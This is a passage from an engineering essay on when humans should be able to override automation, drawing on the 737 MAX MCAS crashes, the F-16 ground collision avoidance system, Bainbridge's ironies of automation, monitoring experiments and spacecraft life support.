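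McDaniel's rule 11 requires critical functions to have a manual backup, redundant automation or both, especially where the pilot may react too slowly. The Space Shuttle was too unstable to fly by hand, so it needed redundant automation. Four computers ran at the same time and compared results, and a fifth held software written by a different contractor. All four had to be running before a failure, since a computer started afterward would need time to load flight data, much as a distracted pilot needs time to catch up.

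### What MCAS did on the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had an override that met few of these requirements. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing's tests and analysis indicated that they would worsen its handling when the nose was high. So Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If the angle-of-attack reading was high while the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by the KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, explains that MCAS was also meant to make the MAX feel so much like its predecessor that pilots would need no simulator training.

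The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. Boeing had classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major". That class did not require the detailed failure analyses that could have exposed the weakness of relying on a single sensor.

Boeing first allowed MCAS to move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, so two uncorrected activations could move the stabiliser through its full 4.2 degrees of nose-down travel. Boeing had tested a 0.6-degree malfunction in a simulator but never a 2.5-degree one. Its engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed pilots would fully correct each.

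Pilots could correct the stabiliser with electric trim switches. This interrupted MCAS but also reset it, so it could act again five seconds after the pilot released the switches. If the pilot only partly reversed each movement, the remainders added up. For example, if MCAS moved the stabiliser 2.5 degrees each time and the pilot moved it back only 2, the stabiliser would reach its limit on the fifth activation.

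Neither the pilots' manual nor their training mentioned MCAS. In discussions that began in March 2016, Boeing had proposed leaving it out, and the FAA agreed. Boeing reasoned that MCAS worked in the background and that existing procedures covered any malfunction.

### The Lion Air flights

On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Bali fitted a Lion Air MAX with a repaired sensor that read 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the control column shook continuously to warn of a stall that was not happening, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. After 12 activations in three minutes and 40 seconds, the crew solved the problem with the cut-out switches, which stop all electric movement of the stabiliser. They moved the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

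The captain reported some warning messages but did not mention the stabiliser or the switches, and somebody set the switches back to normal after landing. The engineer in Jakarta therefore had little reason to suspect the stabiliser. A successful override needs to be recorded, because the fault is still there when the next person takes over.

The aircraft took off again the next morning as Flight 610. Its captain kept countering MCAS with electric trim, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The pull needed on the control column reached 103 pounds, over the regulatory limit of 75. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people aboard.

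Boeing followed FAA guidance and assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds. On both flights they pulled back on the column about that quickly, but KNKT points out that they were reacting to the force on the column and did not know that MCAS was causing it. Pulling back normally interrupts electric nose-down trim on a 737. Boeing disabled this feature whenever MCAS was operating, because otherwise the pilot's pull would have stopped MCAS from trimming the nose down.

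Other factors made the fault harder to diagnose. The emergency checklist described a stabiliser that moved continuously, but this one stopped and started. The false sensor reading also triggered airspeed and altitude warnings, and the noise of the shaking column may have drowned out the sound of the trim wheel turning. The alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors did not work.

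MCAS was not the only cause. Bellamy (2019) counts 89 findings in the report, which also covers the misaligned sensor, incomplete reporting by pilots, poor training and weak oversight of certification.

### The trim wheel on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

After the Lion Air crash, regulators ordered airlines to give pilots written instructions on how to respond, but not formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. On 10 March 2019, an angle-of-attack sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX began giving false readings just after take-off. The crew used the cut-out switches within about 40 seconds of the first MCAS activation, far sooner than the Lion Air crew that survived did.

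By then the stabiliser was far out of position, and the switches had also disabled the pilots' own electric trim. The first officer tried the hand wheel and said it was not working. The engines were still near take-off power and the aircraft was gaining speed. Later the flight recorder registered brief electric trim inputs, which suggests the crew had turned the power back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people aboard died.

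The wheel turns a long screw that tilts the stabiliser, so the pilot has to work against the force of the air on the tail. That force grows roughly with the square of the speed. An increase from 250 to 340 knots nearly doubles it:

(340 / 250)² ≈ 1.85

Pulling back on the column adds to the load because it moves the elevator, which is hinged to the back of the stabiliser. Some older Boeing manuals told pilots to ease the pull for a moment, let the nose drop, turn the wheel and then pull up again. This manoeuvre loses height, and the Ethiopian crew had little to spare.

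*Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), from Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB), includes tests of the wheel in a simulator and on a test rig. According to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, the bureau gave the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS after a false sensor reading.

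French and American investigators thought the Ethiopian report on the 737 MAX crash left out too much of what the crew did. According to AirlineRatings' *French Crash Investigator Slams Ethiopian 737 MAX Report*, the French investigators believed that the captain should have reduced thrust and that high speed together with too little electric trim made the forces on the column and the wheel unmanageable. The US National Transportation Safety Board said the crew could have recovered by following the existing procedures.

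A different response might have saved the aircraft, but the crew would have had to use enough electric trim before cutting it off, and control their speed, while dealing with false warnings. An override that works only if people do the right things in the right order will sometimes fail even with trained crews.

McDaniel wrote his rules for fighters, and Boeing was under no obligation to follow them. They still describe what went wrong rather well.

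| Fault | McDaniel's rule |
|---|---|
| One bad sensor could make MCAS push the nose down | 5: a failed function must not endanger the aircraft; 11: critical functions need a backup or redundancy |
| The manual left out MCAS, and the sensor alert did not work | 2: the pilot can find out the status of any function |
| No warning told the pilots to take over from MCAS | 16: a failed function cues the pilot to take control |
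| Pulling the column stopped other nose-down trim but not MCAS | 7: overrides work consistently across functions |
| Electric trim only paused MCAS, and stopping it for good took a diagnosis and a checklist | 12: one action overrides a critical function |
| The cut-out switches left the stabiliser where MCAS had put it | 15: the system stays safe or neutral until the pilot has control |
| The hand wheel became too heavy to turn | 11: the manual backup has to be usable when needed |

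Authorities grounded the MAX for 20 months. Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and acts only if they agree, according to Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report*. It activates only once in response to a false reading, and the pilot can always overcome it by pulling the column. A disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong, but MCAS can safely stay off because the aircraft can fly without it.

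### When the override causes the harm

McDaniel knew of one aircraft with a manual backup so hard to use that some crews lost their aircraft while practising with it. The switch could fail halfway, leaving part of the system in manual and part in automatic. He concluded that this backup was more dangerous than having no backup.

NASA requires that the crew be able to override high-level software, including an automatic abort, unless switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe. The crew must also be able to steer the spacecraft by hand, but not necessarily during roughly the first 100,000 feet of the climb from Earth. During that part of the climb, the rocket would break up or overheat if it left a narrow path, so a pilot could only copy the automatic guidance.

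Operators may also trigger an override by mistake. NASA requires a spacecraft to survive at least one mistaken action by an operator, even when something else has already failed. This seems to conflict with McDaniel's demand for a single action, since a control that is quick to use is also easy to trigger accidentally. Designers can meet both requirements by giving the override a distinctive shape and position, and by allowing the operator time to undo a mistake.

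The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, which the US Air Force began fielding in 2014, takes control when a pilot does not react to an imminent crash. A computer compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map and calculates the last moment at which a recovery would succeed. If the pilot has not reacted by then, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about 5 g and returns control to the pilot.

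Its developers set three priorities, in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because F-16 pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, and a system that kept interrupting them would itself be dangerous. They would also turn it off, since people tend to ignore or disable alarms that are usually false, as the FAA warns. The system therefore waits to act until an attentive pilot would already have pulled up.

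In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona blacked out in a turn of more than 8 g, and his F-16 went into a steep dive from about 17,000 feet. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The system pulled the aircraft up, and the student regained consciousness in time to fly it home. By 2021 the developers credited the system with saving 11 pilots and 10 aircraft. This count does not show how often the system failed to prevent a crash, but an unconscious pilot in a steep dive would almost certainly have died without it.

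McDaniel's rule 6 requires a machine to query an incapacitated pilot and get no reply before it takes over. The F-16 system does not follow this rule because, with about three seconds left, there is no time to wait for an answer. Its designers instead rely on the flight path as evidence that the pilot is not in control.

### Whether a person should have the last word

McDaniel allows no exceptions to the pilot's authority. He argues that the pilot is legally responsible for the aircraft, so automation is a power that the pilot delegates and can take back at will. Designers also cannot foresee everything, so a person who can see that the machine is wrong needs some way to stop it. On Qantas Flight 72, for example, the pilots' sidesticks briefly had no effect while the computers were acting on false data.

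The argument against letting a person override the system is that people can be slow, mistaken, unconscious or malicious. In March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings A320 locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people aboard. Crew members outside could request entry with an emergency code, but designers had let the person inside refuse the request in order to keep hijackers out.

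Under the FAA's human factors standard, automation should not be able to veto a person's actions without some means of override, unless the person has too little time to decide. This is more useful than a universal rule because designers can use the time budget to tell when the exception applies. It does not cover malicious operators, though. A designer who locks one out has to accept that the same lock may someday stop an honest operator from fixing a mistake.

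When the machine acts before the person does, its action should be brief, and the person should be able to cancel it or switch the function off beforehand. The F-16 system meets these conditions. MCAS acted repeatedly, and nobody had told the Lion Air pilots that it existed.

### Testing an override

The FAA's standard calls for tests in both normal operation and failure modes, under realistic conditions and with representative users. Boeing's assumptions about MCAS show why the users should be representative. KNKT notes that the pilots who demonstrate compliance are test pilots, who normally have exceptional skill and know more about the aircraft's design than airline crews do. They cannot set that knowledge aside even if they try to fly like an average pilot.

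**Surprise drills.** People respond faster to an emergency they expect. In 2013 Stephen Casner and two colleagues gave 18 airline pilots a series of abnormal events in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots did well when the events were presented as they had been in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied more when the events were unexpected. A useful drill therefore happens unannounced, during ordinary work, with a safe way to end it. The tester records detection, diagnosis and action times separately and compares the slowest times with the time budget, since the average can be within the budget even when some people were too late. If 60 operators all succeed, the 95% upper bound on the share who would fail is still about 5%.

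A dead sensor is often easier to recognise than one that reads 21 degrees too high, so testers should include partial failures, such as plausible false readings and a backup that engages only halfway. They should also reproduce each fault's other symptoms. Boeing simulated the stabiliser's movement but not the false sensor reading behind it, so the pilots in its tests never experienced the shaking control column and conflicting instruments that accompanied the false reading in real flights.

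**Loss of displays.** A fault that stops the automation may also blank the screen that shows what happened. One test is to remove the displays and see whether the operator can still tell what state the machine is in, reach the override and confirm that it worked. Confirming this requires a signal from the actuator, because a light on the switch may show only that somebody pressed it.

Reliable automation gives operators little chance to practice their manual skills. The FAA recommends regular periods of manual control during long spells of automatic operation, and says that taking over must not depend on skills that have faded through reliance on automation. It also advises against having anyone only monitor for more than 20 minutes at a time. Drills should include operators just back from a month's leave and operators at the end of a night shift. Each drill should continue until the operator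 has handed the function back to the automation and checked that all of it is running again.

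## Deciding what to do when a test fails

When a function fails a test, the designer can usually change something and test again. There are six choices.

| Choice | Failed test it suits | Example | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow the function | Predictability | Damp the yaw only while the damper is switched on | Who now does the part left out |
| Change the surroundings | Predictability | Fences and platform doors on a driverless metro | Faults inside the machine |
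| Add sensors or actuators | Sensing and control | A strainer that cleans itself | How often the new parts fail |
| Add a machine backup | Reliability | A standby pump with its own power supply | Shared causes and hidden failures |
| Give a person a real task | Any, if the person can do what the machine cannot | An engineer inspects a stopped pump before restarting it | Whether the person has enough time |
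| Leave it manual | Any, if the other choices cost too much or work too badly | A pilot looks out for towers and wires | How often people get it wrong |

A remedy for one failure may not help with another. If a driverless taxi cannot recognise a flooded road, a second computer with the same sensors will miss it too. Narrowing the function helps with the widest range of failures. A delivery robot that never exceeds walking pace meets fewer surprises and does less harm when it fails, so it may not need to be as reliable. After any of these changes, the assessor starts again from the first test, because the function, its domain or its parts have changed.

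People sometimes keep a function for reasons unrelated to the tests. *Adaptive Automation*, a research report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), gives three reasons a task may stay with people: its consequences require human judgement, it is too difficult or expensive to automate, or the necessary sensors do not exist. Engineers can work on the last two, but the first is a decision about who should be responsible, as in McDaniel's rule that a pilot must consent before a weapon fires. An assessor should record such a reason separately, because it is not evidence that a person would do the job more safely.

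### Automating one stage at a time

A function that fails a test often fails in only one part. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a function into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different level, from fully manual to fully automatic. The table applies this model to three familiar functions.

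| Stage | Yaw damper | Clogged strainer on a ship | Driverless taxi at a dark traffic light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquire information | Gyro measures yaw rate | Sensor measures pressure difference | Sensors observe the junction |
| Analyse it | Filter separates fast yawing from slow | Controller compares the reading with a limit | Software recognises that the signal is dark |
| Decide | Control rule sets the rudder angle | Engineer decides when to clean the strainer | Software chooses, and staff sometimes confirm |
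| Act | Actuator moves the rudder | Engineer cleans it by hand | Car crosses |

The strainer needs a person for the last two stages, so it would still need the engineer even with a better sensor. The taxi is delayed at the decision stage, so the company needs either better software for that stage or enough staff to answer every request.

The model also includes criteria for judging a design. The designer proposes a level for each stage and first examines how it affects people's workload and awareness of the situation, and whether it makes them complacent or causes them to lose skills. The designer then considers the automation's reliability and the consequences of wrong decisions and actions, and revises the levels. Earlier criteria left people out. According to Gawron's *Automation in Aviation* (2019), Elwyn Edwards proposed five in 1977: engineering feasibility, cost benefit, reliability,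 accuracy and commercial competition.

Putting the effects on people first makes sense when a person still does part of the function, because the result then depends on how well that person works. This order is less useful for a fully automated function. For example, nobody's workload or alertness affects a yaw damper in normal operation, so its reliability and the harm it could do matter most.

### Reliability and criticality

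McDaniel thought the highest levels of automation suited functions that are highly reliable and not very critical. The 737's yaw damper fits this description better than the 727's, because the 737 depends less on its damper.

Reactor shutdown systems seem to contradict McDaniel, because few functions are more critical but no operator has to approve a shutdown. When a reading passes its limit in a typical pressurised water reactor, the protection system cuts power to the devices that hold up the control rods. The rods fall into the core and stop the chain reaction within seconds.

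The reason is that this type of reactor can fail within a few seconds, with no earlier changes to warn the operator, according to Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She concludes that such a process needs a reliable automatic response, whatever the investment, and that nobody should build it if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

The reactor example is consistent with McDaniel's rule against automating a critical function without a backup or redundancy, because a reactor's protection system has several separate channels. Its designers also chose a mechanism that goes to the safe state when it loses power. Shortening his view to "keep people in charge of critical functions" would make it wrong for reactors. The more critical a function is, the more reliable its automation must be, but this is a reason to prefer a person only if the person would do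 better.

In some cases a person could not do the job at all. Landry (2021), in *System Modeling to Identify Agent Functions in Complex Human-Integrated Systems*, describes fighters that are unstable without their flight computers. The pilot cannot stabilise the aircraft by hand, is not expected to monitor the computers, and has to eject if they fail. Landry argues that automation people cannot supervise must either never fail or degrade gradually enough for a person to take over. No machine can literally never fail, so an assessor needs to set an acceptable failure rate based on the harm a failure would cause, including harm to other people, since the ejection seat protects only the pilot.

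### Bainbridge's ironies

If a machine is not quite reliable enough, the usual answer is to have someone watch it. McDaniel treats a monitoring pilot as a backup that makes the whole system more reliable, though he adds that people are poor at monitoring. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote the best-known explanation of why, in a paper mainly about process plants.

Her starting point is that designers often try to remove the operator, whom they see as unreliable. Designers make mistakes too, and they leave the operator whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks can be an arbitrary collection, usually including watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

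Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can adjust a process smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. After months of only watching a machine, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Operators also need to understand the current state of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop this understanding. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time, and something unusual is probably wrong.

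Having a person watch the subsystem has its own problems. Laboratory studies since the 1940s suggest that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the subsystem instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The automation may also hide a developing fault by correcting for it until it no longer can.

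Bainbridge's most serious objection to human monitoring would apply even if the person were perfectly attentive. Designers use a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a human can, so a human cannot check each decision in real time and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. It is unclear why designers who did not trust human judgement to make the decision should trust it to overrule the computer.

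She does not conclude that people are useless. Her advice depends on how quickly the process can fail and how easily it can stop:

- If stopping is simple and cheap, the machine should stop automatically.
- If the process can run for several minutes while an operator works out what is wrong, a person can decide whether to shut it down.
- If a failure is somewhat faster, well-practised manual responses may buy time, but operators need frequent training on a realistic simulator.
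- If a failure takes only seconds, the response has to be automatic.

The best automation may need the most training, because its operators get little practice from the work. Training can't prepare them for unknown faults, which nobody can simulate, and Bainbridge finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends her idea to the field's own reliance on training, procedures, design and more automation. It uses "irony" to mean a solution that makes a problem worse.

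Adding more people to monitor the subsystem may not help much. McDaniel describes two accidents involving airliners with cockpit crews of three. In 1972, an L-1011 descended into a Florida swamp while its crew dealt with a faulty warning light. In 1984, a DC-10 ran off a runway in New York after its automatic throttle failed and nobody noticed the excessive speed. The warning light distracted the whole L-1011 crew at once, much as a shared cause can disable several redundant parts.

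### Experiments on human monitors

Accidents cannot show how often people monitoring automation catch its failures, so researchers have tried to measure this in experiments. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had 24 adults track a target with a joystick and manage fuel by hand in a simple flight simulation, while a computer checked four meters for malfunctions. The researchers warned the participants that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch any malfunctions it missed.

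Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions. The computer caught 14 of them (87.5%) in every block for some participants and nine (56.25%) in every block for others. For a third group, it alternated between the two rates from block to block. Participants in this third group soon detected more than 80% of the malfunctions the computer missed. Participants with constant reliability kept detecting few of them, whether that reliability was high or low. In the last 20 minutes, the researchers turned off the automatic detection. The participants used to constant reliability then improved but did not catch up with the third group.

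*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 people in total. When the automation's reliability was constant, people became substantially worse at detecting its failures after about 20 minutes. But when they had only the meters to watch, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied.

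This second result suggests that competing work was a large part of the problem. It does not contradict Bainbridge's half-hour limit, because each session lasted only 30 minutes. In another study, people monitored a partly automated car for hazards during a 40-minute simulated drive and became worse at detecting them as the drive went on. Automation does not always impair detection, though. In a simulated air traffic control task in the late 1980s, people helped by a computer were no worse at detecting the conflicts it missed than people working without help.

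The 1992 participants also had far more practice at catching failures than most people who monitor real systems get. The computer missed between 12 and 42 malfunctions an hour, while a machine with a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour fails about once in 11 years of continuous operation. The researchers suggested that complacency could matter even when a system is between 99% and 100% reliable, but had not tested this.

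In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined data from 18 experiments. They ranked each design by its degree of automation, which rises when the machine takes on later stages of a task or does more within a stage. More automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people understood the situation less well and coped worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely when the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action.

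That boundary is the most useful result for an assessor. If a person has to be ready to take over, it may be better to automate the first two stages and leave the decision to the person. Researchers disagree about whether the result holds outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use such data to predict performance in complex workplaces, whose behaviour they consider essentially unpredictable. They would rather derive design principles by observing those workplaces. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the model and argues that simplifying some parts and elaborating others can make it useful to designers.

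Studies of partly automated cars do not settle the dispute. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some earlier studies found that automation left drivers with an unsuitable workload, while others found much the same workload as in manual driving. An assessor can reasonably assume by default that people will monitor poorly, but must run tests in the particular workplace to find out how large the effect is there.

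### When a monitor makes things worse

A human monitor can also do harm by intervening when the automation is working correctly. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, automatic systems shut down the reactor and started emergency pumps to add cooling water. The operators mistakenly thought there was too much water and cut the flow, and part of the core melted.

Suppose a machine makes harmful errors at a rate λ of 10⁻⁵ per hour. A monitor catches a share c of these errors, in this case half, and prevents all the harm from the ones caught. But the monitor also intervenes harmfully at a rate h of 10⁻⁵ per hour. The total rate of harm is

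(1 − c)λ + h = 0.5 × 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁵ = 1.5 × 10⁻⁵

The monitor has increased the harm by 50%, from 88 harmful events a year to about 131 for 1,000 machines running day and night. The monitor makes harmful interventions no more often than the machine makes errors, but every harmful intervention adds to the total, while the monitor prevents only the machine errors it catches.

The monitor reduces harm only if

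h < cλ

In the example, h would have to fall below 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The table shows the effect of changing one number while keeping the others the same.

| Change | Harm per million hours, machine alone | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 15 |
| Monitor catches every error | 10 | 10 |
| Monitor intervenes harmfully a fifth as often | 10 | 7 |
| Machine errs ten times as often | 100 | 60 |
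| Machine errs a tenth as often | 1 | 10.5 |

Being more vigilant cannot by itself make this monitor worthwhile, because even catching every error would only bring the total back to what it was without a monitor. The monitor would be worthwhile if they made fewer harmful interventions or if the machine were worse. A monitor who was valuable when the machine was new can become a hazard as the machine improves, even if the monitor's performance stays the same.

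The most practical change is often to limit what the monitor can do. Suppose the monitor can only send the machine to a safe state, and a needless stop does a tenth as much harm as a machine error. The total harm is then equivalent to six machine errors per million hours, and the monitor is worth having. This works only if the machine can stop safely.

Human monitors do prevent accidents. On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew saved their aircraft from MCAS by turning off the stabiliser's electric motor. But a good machine is nearly always right, so a monitor has far more opportunities to intervene wrongly than rightly. Alarms have the same problem. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, blame many false alarms on designers who ignore how rare the condition is when they set the alarm's sensitivity.

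An assessor can estimate c by injecting faults without warning, but h is harder to measure. To show with 95% confidence that h is below 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, operators would need 600,000 hours of monitoring without a harmful intervention. That is 300 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year, or three years for a hundred people. Few operators keep such records, so the claim that a human monitor adds safety usually rests on judgement. Landry similarly notes that society is uncomfortable with fully automating safety-critical systems, but that it is unclear exactly what safety benefit the human provides.

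### Giving a person a real task

If a function needs a person, the designer can give that person work that keeps them involved. A rough way to check whether the work does this is to consider what would happen if the person left the room. They have a real task if the function would stop or get visibly worse, but they are a monitor if nobody would notice their absence until the machine failed.

McDaniel cites a 1985 design study of commercial aircraft by Chambers and Nagel, which concluded that a partly automated cockpit, with the pilot doing the planning and procedures, would be more reliable than a totally automatic one that the pilot only monitored. Like the FAA, Bainbridge recommends regular periods of manual control, or simulator practice where that is impossible.

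Another approach is adaptive automation, which moves tasks between person and machine as conditions change. In a separate experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues automated one of three simulated flight tasks for ten minutes at a time. This helped people with some of the remaining tasks, though the benefit shrank with practice. Their performance did not suffer when they returned to manual control. They were also supposed to note small deviations in the automated task, and later reported 50% of them for tracking, 40% for watching the meters and 25% for fuel management. O'Hara and Higgins found that adaptive automation also helped operators recognise failures and recover from them, but they call this research limited.

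A person and a machine can also share a task. A car can add gentle forces to the wheel while the driver steers (shared control), or the driver and the car can take turns driving (traded control). *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) presents the choice as a debate about which better avoids the pitfalls of automation.

Giving the person a real task has drawbacks. The person will make mistakes, and the machine may have to work more slowly or less efficiently so that the person can follow it. Checking the machine's work can also cancel out the benefit of using it. Bainbridge describes a study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

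### The case against dividing up the work

Many researchers object to listing functions and assigning each to a person or a machine. The practice goes back to a 1951 report by the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues, which compared what people and machines each do best. Bainbridge considered such lists insufficient because they leave out how the person and the machine will work together and how the person will stay skilled and motivated. In 2002 Sidney Dekker and David Woods argued that the lists rest on the false assumption that a machine can replace a person in one task without changing the rest of the work.

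When a ship's engineer comes to clean a strainer, they also look over the machinery nearby. With a self-cleaning strainer, nobody visits that part of the engine room, so the ship loses an inspection that was never on any list. The new strainer also creates work, because somebody has to maintain its motor and learn how it fails.

The criticism is largely right, and Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens accept its premise. They write that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and can require new coordination. The order of their criteria reflects this. But a designer still has to decide whether to fit the motor. If designers refuse to allocate functions, whatever is cheap or technically possible gets automated and the operator is left with the rest, which is the outcome Bainbridge criticised.

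Landry points out that no accepted, definitive method exists for making that choice, but he proposes one limit on what machines can do. They can detect and correct a danger, but he argues that people must often decide how much margin to keep, such as the distance behind a truck, because a larger margin slows traffic. Driverless taxis now set their own following distance, which weakens the proposed limit, although people still decide how cautious the software should be.

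The designer can treat each allocation as a prediction about how the work will change, and then test it. In the engine room, that would mean following the engineers for a few weeks before fitting the new strainers, recording everything they notice or fix, and checking who or what does each of those things once the strainers are in. If nothing and no one does an important task, the designer can add a sensor, schedule an inspection or keep the old strainer. McDaniel advised in 1988 that, until designers knew better, it might be wiser to leave a function to the pilot than to automate it poorly.

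## Life support in spacecraft

NASA has wanted automatic life support since the 1960s, but people still do much of the work. Life support has to keep the cabin's temperature and pressure steady, supply oxygen, remove carbon dioxide and excess moisture, and provide clean water. Tanks and absorbent canisters can do most of this on a short flight, but they would weigh too much on a long one, so the spacecraft has to recycle its air and water.

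The table applies the three tests to each function, assuming equipment like that of the International Space Station.

| Function | Predictability | Sensing and control | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Pass: crew and equipment give off heat within known limits | Pass: thermometers, heaters and a cooling loop | Pass, with spare pumps and heaters |
| Pressure | Pass for slow leaks; a crack can appear anywhere | Pass for topping up the air; fail for finding and patching a leak | Pass, with spare valves, until the gas runs out |
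| Oxygen from tanks | Pass: each person uses about 0.84 kg a day | Pass: a sensor and a valve | Pass, with a backup sensor, since excess oxygen feeds fires |
| Carbon dioxide removal | Pass: output rises with exercise, within known limits | Pass: a sensor, fans and absorbent beds | Pass only with a second unit or someone to make repairs |
| Water recycling | Fail: the chemistry and the microbes change over months | Fail: some contaminants show up only in samples taken by hand | Fail: parts clog and wear out |
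| Coordinating the recycling | Fail: a fault in one unit affects the others | Partial: it needs sensors and powered valves on every link | Fail: it depends on all the units |

The control loops that pass these tests are not much more complicated than a home thermostat. *HabSim* is a computer model of a deep-space habitat that can simulate fires, moonquakes and meteorite strikes. Its temperature controller turns on heaters when the air is too cold and a cooling system when it is too warm (*HabSim*, 2025).

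### Why recycling is harder

Recycling links functions that would otherwise be separate. To make oxygen, an electrolysis unit splits water:

2H₂O → 2H₂ + O₂

A second unit, the Sabatier reactor, can then combine the leftover hydrogen with carbon dioxide from the crew's breath to recover some of the water:

CO₂ + 4H₂ → CH₄ + 2H₂O

Four people use about 3.4 kg of oxygen a day. Making that much by electrolysis takes 3.8 kg of water and leaves 0.42 kg of hydrogen. They also breathe out about 4.2 kg of carbon dioxide, which would need 0.76 kg of hydrogen to react completely. The reactor therefore runs out of hydrogen after using little more than half of the carbon dioxide. Its best operating rate depends on how much oxygen the electrolysis unit is making. That in turn depends on the supply of clean water, which the reactor partly determines.

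Tanks loosen these links. If a week's water is stored, the oxygen supply can continue while someone repairs the water recycler. Jones describes a 1966 test in which people lived in a closed chamber with a prototype recycling system. The system worked without close control partly because the chamber held so much air that the levels of oxygen, carbon dioxide and moisture changed slowly. He expects that spacecraft with smaller tanks and more complete recycling will need more capable controllers. A designer can avoid some automation by carrying more water and gas, but this adds weight.

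### Fifty years of plans

A 1966 life support study by the contractor General Dynamics proposed roughly the division of labour that exists today. Automatic controls, with manual overrides, would regulate pressure, temperature, oxygen, carbon dioxide and humidity. The crew would start, monitor, maintain and shut down the equipment. A 1970 design from another contractor, Hamilton Standard, added automatic fault detection, but the crew still had to take measurements by hand to find the failed part.

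NASA then became more ambitious about automation. One planner wrote in 1982 that the complexity of a recycling system made automation "a necessity". In the late 1980s, NASA, Boeing and university researchers built software to diagnose faults in the life support system of Freedom, a planned space station. But one of the researchers warned in 1990 that complete automation might not be feasible, because the basic processes and the way they were controlled needed adjustment.

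NASA scaled back Freedom in 1991 and based the International Space Station's life support on Freedom's subsystems. During the design work, engineers found supervisory control infeasible, but NASA expected to add it later. According to Jones, NASA still had not added it by 2019, and each unit had its own conventional controller.

A narrower attempt followed in 2004, when the detailed specification for the station's water recovery system required fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR). The system had to detect a fault, identify the failed part and restore service automatically. NASA deleted the requirement in 2006 because it was too difficult to implement. Once the equipment was in orbit and breaking down, the agency set aside system-wide automation and worked on making the subsystems more reliable and easier to maintain. Its life support technology roadmaps of 2010 and 2015 mentioned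 neither automation nor FDIR.

Jones's main explanation is a lack of practice. NASA has operated only one recycling life support system in space, while there are about a billion cars, and carmakers have had decades of competition and huge budgets to improve their automation. The station's equipment also fails often, is hard to maintain and takes considerable human effort even in normal operation. He thinks better recycling and reliability matter much more at present than advanced control. In 2003 he and a colleague, Boulanger, had already concluded that simple controls were adequate for life support and that advanced ones added complexity without clearly improving reliability.

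The kind of fault may be a better explanation than the small number of units. The number of units cannot be the whole explanation, because engineers build many spacecraft in ones and twos, and Jones himself notes that FDIR is now common in aerospace. When a computer fails, software can switch to a spare, but a clogged filter, like a ship's clogged strainer, needs a person. For much of the water system, automatic recovery would have required new hardware as well as new software, so it was reasonable to work on the hardware first.

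### The 91-day test with four crew

Engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center went on developing automation on the ground. In a 1997 test, four people lived in a sealed habitat for 91 days. Machines regenerated the oxygen for three of them, and wheat growing in a separate chamber produced enough for the fourth. During parts of the test, an incinerator burned the crew's solid waste every four days, using oxygen and producing carbon dioxide for the wheat.

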